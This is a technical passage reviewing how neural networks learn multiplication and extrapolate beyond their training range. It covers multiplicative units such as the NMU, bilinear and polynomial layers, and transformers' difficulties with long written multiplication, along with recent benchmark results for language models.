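The target was 0.5 − 0.1·x1 − x1·x2. With the product as an input, this is a weighted sum, so the regression only had to find 0.5, −0.1 and −1, which it did to within rounding error. The network had the same inputs but still had to extrapolate, because the product reached 4 in the test and never exceeded 1.44 in training.

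The designer doesn't have to know the right product in advance if a method can select it from a list of candidates. Aguilar and colleagues also used SINDy, which runs a regression on many candidate terms and drops those with small coefficients. Given polynomial terms in x1 and x2, it kept three and extrapolated almost perfectly. When the terms were built from tanh(x1) and tanh(x2) instead, the normalized squared error was 0.1% inside the training range and 13% outside it. The list of candidates also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 100 inputs have 4,950 products of two different inputs and 161,700 products of three.

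A model that includes the right product can still extrapolate badly if its training data are noisy and cover a narrow range. Suppose a regression on x1, x2 and x1·x2 has 150 examples with both inputs between 1 and 2, and noise of standard deviation 0.2. The true coefficient of x1·x2 is 1, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. An error of that size alone shifts the prediction at x1 = x2 = 6 by about 4, where the correct answer is 36. If the inputs lie between 1.1 and 1.2 instead, the standard error is about 20 and the prediction is useless. Without noise, four examples at the corners of either square of inputs would be enough to find every coefficient exactly.

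In some problems, a network can extrapolate by approximating a product of its input features. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict sin(x)·cos(2x) from the sines and cosines of x and 2x, using values of x between −π and π, and tested them between 2π and 4π. Linear regression had a test error of about 82%, because no weighted sum of these inputs equals the product, while a standard network had an error of 2.5%. Sines and cosines repeat, so the network's inputs covered the same values in testing as in training, and its approximation remained accurate.

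Such a network still needs more data when more inputs interact. In another experiment with repeating inputs, the target involved four inputs jointly. The network's out-of-range R² was 0.67 with 256 examples and 0.99 with 625. With six inputs, it was 0.70 with 4,096 examples and 0.99 with 15,625.

### The Neural Multiplication Unit

Madsen and Johansen designed the Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) to learn which of its inputs to multiply. Its output is

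z = (W1·x1 + 1 − W1)·(W2·x2 + 1 − W2)·…·(Wn·xn + 1 − Wn).

A weight of 1 makes a factor equal to its input, and a weight of 0 makes it 1, which leaves the input out of the product. The relevance gates in the Neural Power Unit use the same mixture of an input and 1. Since the NMU takes no logarithms, inputs of −3 and 5 with weights of 1 give −15.

The gradient for one weight is

∂z/∂W1 = (x1 − 1) × (the product of all the other factors).

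For a single training example with inputs 3 and 5 and the answer 15, if both weights start at 1/2, the factors are 2 and 3, so the output z is 6. The gradient of the output is 2 × 3 = 6 for W1 and 4 × 2 = 8 for W2. The gradient of the squared loss (z − 15)² is −108 for W1 and −144 for W2. A step of size 0.001 raises the weights to 0.608 and 0.644, and the output rises to 7.92. The weights keep growing until both reach 1 and the output is 15.

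After each step, training clamps the weights to the interval from 0 to 1. Without this limit, weights of 2 and 0.5 would also fit the example, because the factors would be 5 and 3. Within the limit, raising either weight raises the output, so the output reaches 15 only when both weights are 1.

The gradient formula also shows which inputs make learning difficult. An input close to 1 gives its own weight almost no gradient, because including it barely changes the product. An input of −1 with a weight of 1/2 gives a factor of exactly 0, so that example provides no gradient for any other weight.

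Starting the weights at an average of 1/2 favors neither including nor excluding an input. If the inputs average zero, the output starts at about (1/2)^n on average, whereas the logarithmic unit in the earlier example started at about 16 billion. Madsen and Johansen calculate that the starting weights should have a variance of 1/4 to keep the outputs' variance near 1. This conflicts with the clamping, because weights between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/2 can only have that variance if each starts at exactly 0 or 1.

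A sparsity penalty pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. It is proportional to the average of min(W, 1 − W), which is zero at both ends and largest at 1/2. In the main multiplication task, the penalty was off for the first million steps, rose steadily during the second million and then stayed at full strength. The delay gives each weight time to reach the correct side of 1/2 before the penalty pushes it toward the nearer end.

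Madsen and Johansen tested the penalty and the clamping by removing them, with 50 seeds for each setup. The NMU needed neither when it had only two hidden units. With more, it failed without the penalty, but removing the clamping made little difference because the penalty also pulls back weights outside the interval.

Small errors in the weights matter less in an NMU than in a product unit, where the weights are exponents. If both weights are 0.99 instead of 1, the NMU's output is 1.7% too low at x1 = x2 = 6 and 2.0% too low at x1 = x2 = 1,000. A product unit with the same weights is 3.5% too low at 6 and 13% too low at 1,000.

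### How often it learns to multiply

In the 100-number benchmark, a layer called the Neural Addition Unit, whose weights lie between −1 and 1, adds up the right entries and feeds the sums to the NMU. With the default ranges, this network passed in 98 of 100 runs. The NALU's multiplying half, with its own adding layer before it, passed in 31, and the full NALU passed in none. The NMU also learned faster, first passing after a median of 1.4 million steps, versus 2.8 million for the NALU's multiplying half.

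On the four-input task, (x1 + x2)·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4), the NMU succeeded in 94% of runs, the NALU's multiplying half in 13% and the full NALU in 26%. The NMU took a median of 14,000 steps, compared with 55,000 for the multiplying half and 70,000 for the full NALU.

Much of the improvement comes from giving up division. Madsen and Johansen built two versions of the logarithmic unit with weights limited to between 0 and 1, which prevents division. One kept the weights in range with a sigmoid and passed the default benchmark in 100% of runs. The other used the NMU's clamping and penalty and passed in 93%, so the benchmark did not require multiplying directly. The NMU did better when the network had many more hidden units, most of which the multiplying unit has to ignore, and when the inputs had mixed signs.

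The table shows how often each network passed on different operations, with 100 seeds each. S and T are the two sums.

| Network | S·T | S² | S + T | S − T | S/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMU after an adding layer | 98% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Logarithmic unit, sigmoid weights | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic unit, clamped weights | 93% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NALU's multiplying half | 31% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
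| Full NALU | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Two Neural Addition Units | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| ReLU network | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% |

Most networks succeeded only at the operations built into them. The NMU also learned to square, with the adding layer selecting the same block twice. Its 56% on subtraction probably comes from the adding layer, which can compute S − T in one step for the NMU to pass along. The adding layer can't compute S + T this way, because entries that belong to both blocks would need a weight of 2.

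Giving the network both operations did not solve the problem. With a gate in the second layer to choose between the NMU and an addition unit, 62% of runs learned multiplication and 37% learned addition. With gates in both layers, no run learned either operation. Madsen and Johansen attribute this failure to the NMU's starting weights, which are designed for inputs that average zero. The raw numbers entering the first layer have a nonzero average.

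Like the other units, the NMU never learned the task from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. A sum of 25 such numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.5% of its mean, so the interaction accounts for roughly 0.001% of the target's variance. For inputs between 1 and 2, that share is about 0.07%.

### Multiplying digits in images

A multiplying unit inside a larger network often receives its inputs from other layers. Madsen and Johansen tested this case with MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A convolutional network turned each image into a number, and the NMU multiplied it by the running product of the earlier digits. They trained the network and the NMU together on sequences of two images, with the product as the only label.

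A run passed if its error was close to that of a system that had multiplication built in and only had to learn to read the digits. The NMU did not prevent the image network from learning and, in tests of up to 20 images, extrapolated to sequences much longer than those in training.

Early runs sometimes found an unintended solution. The NMU's weight was 0.1, and the image network returned 81 for the digit 9. The factor was then

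0.1·81 + 0.9 = 9.

The same trick works for every digit if the image network returns 9 less than 10 times the digit, such as 21 for a 3. The products are correct, but the image network no longer outputs the digits' values, and the NMU's weight no longer shows that it multiplies by its input.

To prevent this, Madsen and Johansen added a penalty proportional to (1 − W)·(1 − m)², where m is the average output of the image network. The penalty is zero when W is 1. Without it, the success rate was similar but the weights were quite different, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

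### Sigma-pi, bilinear and gated layers

The NMU belongs to a much older family of multiplying units. The table gives a typical formula for one output of each kind. Here w·x is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together, counting repeats.

| Unit | Formula | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-pi | w_1·(product of group 1) + w_2·(product of group 2) + … | size of the largest group |
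| Pi-sigma | (w_1·x + b_1)·…·(w_k·x + b_k) | k |
| NMU | (W1·x1 + 1 − W1)·…·(Wn·xn + 1 − Wn) | n, each input at most once |
| Bilinear | (w·x + b)·(v·x + c) | 2 |
| Gated, with ReLU | ReLU(w·x + b)·(v·x + c) | 2, in pieces |
| Gated, with a sigmoid | σ(w·x + b)·(v·x + c) | not a polynomial |

A sigma-pi unit can express any polynomial if it has a weight for every possible product, but the number of weights grows quickly. By the formula in *(MPO)²* (Ciolli, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026), a polynomial in 100 inputs has 5,151 coefficients at degree 2, 176,851 at degree 3 and about 1.7 billion at degree 6. The paper reduces the number of weights by storing the coefficients as a chain of small tensors (multidimensional tables).

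A pi-sigma unit multiplies a few weighted sums instead of giving every possible product of inputs its own weight. With 100 inputs and degree 6, it has just 606 adjustable numbers, but it can express only polynomials that factor into six weighted sums. The NMU is a special case in which each factor depends on a single input.

Bilinear layers often combine two separate lists of inputs. *Gated networks* (2015) gives the general formula

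ŷ_j = σ(Σ_i Σ_k W_ijk·x_i·h_k),

where σ is an optional activation function. The name comes from the case without σ, in which the output is linear in x when h is fixed and linear in h when x is fixed. With 100 numbers in each list and 100 outputs, the layer has a million weights. A cheaper version first computes, say, 100 weighted sums of each list, multiplies them in pairs and takes weighted sums of the results, which needs only 30,000.

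The same operation can be written as one input setting the weights applied to another. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one list of inputs passes through an ordinary linear layer that outputs a weight matrix, and the network applies this matrix to the other list. A network that generates another network's weights is called a hypernetwork.

*Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki et al., 2020) treats gating, hypernetworks and attention as versions of one operation. It shows that layers with multiplicative interactions strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent.

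*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) shows that a ReLU network that receives two lists of inputs side by side cannot represent a bilinear function of them exactly on any region with an interior, however small, because the network's graph consists of flat pieces. If one input instead sets the weight on the other, the product is exact. The paper applies this to control problems where the same command can have opposite effects in different situations, so the right action depends on a sign multiplied by a state.

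When a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs, its biases are important. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) expands the layer into

(Wx)⊙(Vx) + (c⊙Wx + b⊙Vx) + b⊙c,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. These are an interaction, a linear part and a constant. Without the biases b and c, only the interaction remains, and the layer has to represent even a linear relation with quadratic terms. With them it is very flexible in theory, but training often doesn't use the biases as intended.

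A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so it computes x1·x2 exactly if one sum selects x1 and the other selects x2. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) shows that layers of these units can be described with only linear operations and three-way tables of numbers. The table holds a coefficient for each pair of inputs and each output, so researchers can look for a product in the weights instead of inferring it from test examples.

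Gated layers can multiply correctly far outside the training range only if the gate can keep growing. Two units with ReLU gates compute the product exactly for all numbers:

ReLU(x1)·x2 − ReLU(−x1)·x2 = x1·x2.

The same formula works with GELU in place of ReLU, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z.

A sigmoid gate never exceeds 1, so the output of one gated layer grows at most linearly with its inputs. The layer can approximate a product near zero. For example, 20·[σ(0.1·x1) − σ(−0.1·x1)]·x2 is 34.96 at x1 = x2 = 6, close to the correct 36. At x1 = x2 = 60, it is 1,194 instead of 3,600 because the difference between the gates has nearly reached its limit of 1. A layer that multiplies two of its inputs can therefore fail a test outside the training range, as a tanh network does.

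### Polynomial networks outside the training range

Polynomial networks reach higher degrees by multiplying repeatedly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, study a version in which each layer multiplies the previous result by a new function of the original inputs:

y_1 = ReLU(W_1·x), y_n = ReLU(W_n·x)⊙y_(n−1).

The output is a weighted sum of the entries of y_N, apart from constant scaling factors. The paper proves that, in the linearised regime at infinite width, the output of this network far from the data follows a polynomial of degree at most N along any direction. It also proves that deeper standard networks continue in straight lines, extending an earlier result for networks with one hidden layer.

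A network that can curve may still follow the wrong curve. Another of their theorems gives a condition under which a network with N = 2 extrapolates quadratic targets in d variables exactly. The training data must contain d perpendicular unit vectors, one along each axis, and their negatives. As stated, this condition can't be enough for a product of different inputs. At each of these points, at least one of x1 and x2 is zero, so x1·x2 is zero and the examples are identical to those of a target that is zero everywhere. Telling the two targets apart requires examples where both x1 and x2 are nonzero.

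Their experiment used x1² + x2², which has no such interaction. The polynomial network extrapolated well when the training data covered all directions, but failed when both inputs were always positive. A standard network continued in a straight line. The running example's inputs, which lie between 1 and 2, are also always positive, so the polynomial network might not extrapolate a product from that range either.

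The ReLUs cause part of this difficulty because they switch on and off in different directions. Without them, the network is a polynomial, and two polynomials that agree exactly on any square agree everywhere. If a bilinear unit fits x1·x2 exactly when both inputs are between 1 and 2, it also multiplies correctly at 6 or 6,000, but a close fit doesn't guarantee this.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether multiplication helps with images. They trained networks to do arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, using 90 of the 100 possible pairs, and tested them on the other 10. After rounding the outputs to whole numbers, they measured these accuracies on the unseen pairs:

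| Network | Without multiplying layers | With multiplying layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 43.6% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional | 61.7% | 82.5% |

The gain almost disappeared when answers off by 1 also counted as correct. The fully connected networks then scored 88.7% without multiplying layers and 88.9% with them, so the multiplying layers mainly made the answers more precise. The test used new pairs of familiar digits, not larger numbers.

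In a separate experiment, image classifiers were trained on darkened pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 0.1, and tested on pictures with values up to 1. Classifiers with and without multiplying layers were about equally accurate at the training brightness, but those with multiplying layers were more accurate on brighter pictures.

### The cost of building in the wrong operation

Someone has to choose which operation to build in, and it helps only if it matches the target. In the 100-number benchmark, the network with an NMU never learned S + T, and the linear network never learned S·T.

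Polynomial networks also risk including terms of unnecessary degree, as deep networks with quadratic activations do. Suppose a polynomial network has learned x1·x2 from inputs between 1 and 2, but its output also includes an unwanted term, 0.01·(2x1 − 3)^k. Inside the training range, this term never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude. The table shows its size at x1 = 6.

| Degree k of the unwanted term | Error at x1 = 6 |
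|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 65.6 |
| 8 | 430,467 |

At x1 = x2 = 6, the best plane, which uses no multiplication of inputs, is wrong by about 20. A network with an unwanted term of degree 4 would be even further off there, despite having a far smaller error inside the training range. Stacked bilinear layers can easily produce such terms by accident, since each layer can double the degree.

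Aguilar and colleagues observed this kind of failure with sin(x). A sparse polynomial of degree 9 fitted the sine between −π and π with an error that rounded to 0.0%. Between π and 3π, its error was over 9,999%, compared with 155.9% for a standard network. A sparse polynomial extrapolated perfectly when the target was itself a polynomial of degree 9.

Transforming only some of the inputs can be worse than transforming none. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on a repeating function that combined four inputs multiplicatively, then tested it on inputs shifted by one full period. They replaced some of the inputs with their sines and cosines, which is the right transformation for this function. The table gives the network's root-mean-square errors.

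| Inputs transformed | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.353 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.013 | 0.599 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.535 |
| All 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.246, so every incomplete set of transformations did worse than a constant prediction. Because the target multiplies the inputs' effects, an error in one input's effect changes the contribution of all the others. Transforming two inputs gave a lower in-range error than transforming none, so a designer who relied on that score would have preferred the version that extrapolated worst.

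## Multiplying written numbers with transformers

Multiplying written numbers is a different problem from the multiplication described so far, and it is hard for different reasons. To multiply 37 by 28, a language model receives a row of symbols and has to produce the symbols 1, 0, 3 and 6.

In the running example, larger numbers are larger inputs, and a standard network fails on them because its output can't grow fast enough. In written multiplication, every input and output is one of the same ten digits however large the number is, so the growth bound on standard networks doesn't matter. Testing outside the training range now means using numbers with more digits. For example, a model might train on factors of up to five digits and then have to multiply 50-digit factors.

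A network can memorize the 100 products of two single digits. The harder part is picking the right pairs of digits, adding up their products and carrying. The product of 8,331 and 5,015 is 41,779,965, and an error of 1 in the ten-thousands digit changes it by only 0.02%. That would be an excellent result for a network that predicts quantities, but a written answer has to match every digit.

### Partial products and carries

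Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a_0 and b_0 are the units. Position k of the answer receives the digit products whose positions add up to k:

s_k = the sum of a_i·b_j over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from position k − 1 gives the running sum for position k. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 37 × 28, the steps are:

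| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 7×2 + 3×8 = 38 | 5 | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 3×2 = 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the last digit of one factor can affect every digit of the answer. For example, 37 × 28 is 1,036, but 37 × 27 is 999. When both factors have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of a digit from each factor, the thousands digit depends on ten such products, and the leading digit depends on all 16.

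Language models normally write the leading digit first, before writing any of the carries it depends on. Reversing the answer puts the digits in a more convenient order, but the model still doesn't write the carries. After writing 6 and 3 in the example, it needs the carry of 4, which appears nowhere in the answer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that reversing the digits helped when one factor had a single digit, but made little difference by itself when both factors had several.

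### Attention already multiplies

Current language models are transformers, which represent each symbol by a vector, or list of numbers. Their attention layers combine the vectors at different positions. The output at position i is

Σ_j p_ij·(V·x_j), where p_ij is proportional to exp((Q·x_i)·(K·x_j)/√d).

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors at positions i and j. Q, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and d is the number of entries in the vector Q·x_i. For each i, the attention weights p_ij are positive and add up to 1.

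This formula multiplies inputs by inputs in two places. The exponent contains a dot product of two transformed inputs, and the resulting attention weight then multiplies a third transformed input. Attention is therefore related to the gated layers described earlier, and a missing multiplication operation can't be the whole reason transformers struggle with written products.

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing which digits to combine. The researchers trained transformers on 3% of the million possible products of two three-digit numbers and tested them on the rest. An ordinary transformer got 6.5% of the unseen products right. Accuracy rose to 77.5% when the attention scores were combined with an adjustable mask that initially favored the pairs of digits used in long multiplication, although the mask adds no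 new arithmetic operation. Building the same pattern into the starting values of Q and K raised accuracy only to about 10%, and the researchers argue that training erases such a pattern.

### Why a small transformer gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a model that fails at multiplication with one that succeeds to find out what the failing model lacks. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. The table shows how often each model got the whole answer right.

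| Training method | Layers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | under 1% |
| Standard | 12 | under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Running sums as an additional target | 2 | 99% |

The standard models got about 80% of the individual digits right. The two-layer model was correct on only about 1% of its training examples too, so overfitting was not the problem.

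With standard training, the models quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer. The first digit is probably easy because the leading digits of the factors nearly determine it. The models later learned the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in the middle. The error on these digits stopped falling even though they were the only remaining source of gradient.

Implicit chain of thought, the method that reached 100%, begins with training examples that include the partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, the training program removes eight more symbols from the start of these intermediate steps, until only the factors and the answer remain and the model writes the answer directly.

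Bai and colleagues traced how the model multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head (a copy of the attention formula with its own weights) attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at the current position. The second layer retrieves the information required for each output digit from these positions. The hundreds digit depends on the pairs (a_2, b_0), (a_1, b_1) and (a_0, b_2), along with those that determine the carry. The model had stored (a_2, b_0) at the position of b_0, and (a_1, b_1) and (a_0, b_2) at the position of b_2.

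A first-layer head stores a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. If the attention weights are fixed, this sum contains no interaction between the digits. But it can still identify the pair, so later layers can convert it into the right product, like looking up an entry in a multiplication table. The successful model may therefore use attention mainly to bring the right digits together, and multiply them in later layers.

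The researchers could also read the running sum from the successful model's internal values with a simple linear formula, but the same method was much less accurate on the standard model. They therefore trained a standard two-layer model to predict the running sum twice as it wrote each digit, each time from a weighted sum of a single attention head's output values. This raised accuracy to 99% without any written steps in training.

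This is good evidence that the standard model lacked the running sums. However, the researchers had to know the algorithm to supply those sums. They also trained and tested only on four-digit factors, so the 99% score doesn't show that the model could multiply five-digit numbers.

A fixed number of layers does not rule out a general solution. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) draws on earlier proofs that fixed-depth circuits can multiply numbers of any length if they can get wider as the numbers get longer. Training may still fail to find such a solution.

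### Changing the layout

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies between digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that these dependencies come from writing the digits in a row and disappear with a better layout.

Wei placed all the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, so that long multiplication only requires moving values diagonally, adding them and passing on carries between neighboring cells. A network with only 321 parameters learned this local rule from factors of 2 to 6 bits (binary digits). Applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every random pair tested, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to apply the steps repeatedly, they failed on numbers longer than those in training.

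The result shows how simple the adding and carrying can be, but the grid already contained the digit products, so the network didn't have to work out which digits to multiply. Its training data also gave the correct result of every step, and it rounded its values to whole numbers after each step, which stopped small errors from building up. Wei accepts that a transformer that reads the digits in a row does face long-range dependencies, so the two explanations are compatible.

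### Systems that handle much longer numbers

According to the summary of earlier work in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), special input formats, written steps and other techniques typically let transformers do arithmetic on numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, though accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. A few other systems go much further.

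Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU in 2015. Like Wei's network, it applies a local rule repeatedly, but it learned only from problems and their answers. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, it could multiply random binary numbers of 2,000 digits.

Eric Price and colleagues later found that only a few seeds and settings produced models that worked at this length, according to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025). All the trained models failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits. Tests on random numbers can miss such failures because random numbers rarely produce long chains of carries.

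Papazov and colleagues built an agent that works on a grid of squares, as a pupil might on squared paper. At each step, it reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there, and then moves to a neighboring square or stops. Its memory is a vector h, which it updates by

h → A_x·h,

where A_x is a learned matrix for the symbol x that it has just read. Two further sets of matrices determine what it writes and where it moves.

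The agent learned from traces of a correct program for long multiplication. The traces showed everything the program read and wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. The training factors had at most five digits. The 2025 agents made no errors on factors of up to 600 binary or 180 decimal digits, at which point the computer ran out of memory. In the 2026 study, the best agents reached the test limit of 1,000 digits in both binary and decimal, although some training schedules failed.

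| System | Information in training | Longest training factors | Longest factors multiplied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU, binary | answers only | 20 digits | 2,000 digits if random, at most 8 if highly regular |
| Wei's network, binary | digit products and every step | 6 digits | 4,096 digits, random pairs only |
| 2025 agent, binary | reads, writes and moves | 5 digits | 600 digits |
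| 2025 agent, decimal | reads, writes and moves | 5 digits | 180 digits |
| 2026 agents, binary and decimal | reads, writes and moves | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The tests of the agents included every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, the kind of input that had revealed the Neural GPU's errors. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes 15,012,991 correct steps in a row.

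No finite set of tests can show that an agent multiplies factors of every length correctly, so in 2026 Papazov and colleagues converted trained agents into explicit programs with a finite number of states and proved that these programs do. The proof also covers the neural agents if their internal states always stay close enough to those of the programs. The researchers' tests support this assumption but don't prove it.

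They also constructed a faulty program for binary multiplication that reproduces every possible training trace but stops too early on longer numbers. The same problem arises with quantities, where data between 1 and 2 cannot determine a function beyond 2. The faulty program has 38 states, and the correct one has 32. Six configurations of the trained agents were large enough to represent the faulty program, yet five of them reached the test limit. Gradient descent evidently favored the general rule in this setting, but the reason is unknown.

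The agents had a much easier task than the Neural GPU because their training showed them how to carry out each step of a multiplication procedure, while the Neural GPU had to learn a procedure without being shown the steps.

### What current language models can do

Language models can write down intermediate steps too, then read back the carries and partial products instead of recomputing them. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as external working memory. For example, *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) divides long multiplication into four small skills: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, extracting a digit and attaching it to the result. To multiply 5,847 by 2, the model first writes that 7 × 2 = 14, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 1.

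Each step has to be small enough for the model to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer transformer that wrote the single-digit products correctly and put the zeros in the right places. It then had to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and its final answers to multi-digit problems were all wrong.

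Large models can now do a surprising amount of multiplication without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct without written steps |
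|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues caution against ranking the models by these figures, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Still, the best scores show that some transformers can multiply four-digit numbers in a single step. The failure that Bai and colleagues studied is specific to small models with standard training.

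*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that in earlier tests, accuracy dropped quickly as numbers grew longer and carries accumulated. The best recent models do much better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, sanand0 (2025) gave 67 models seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly.

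The published summary doesn't include how much working these models wrote out, so the result can't be compared directly with the one above. According to the summary, no model solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025. But the answer key was wrong at the time because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product, so the improvement on that problem is uncertain.

For very long numbers, the most reliable method is to let the model use a calculator or write code. In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models had to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits, with 22 on average, in responses of at most 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Squaring a 22-digit number by long multiplication involves 484 digit products, too many to write out within that limit.

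Without a calculator, most of the six open models got almost none of the 1,000 squares right. With a calculator, four of the six got nearly all of them right, and another got about two thirds. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, still got every answer wrong. The calculator does the arithmetic, but the model has to send it the right numbers and copy the result correctly.
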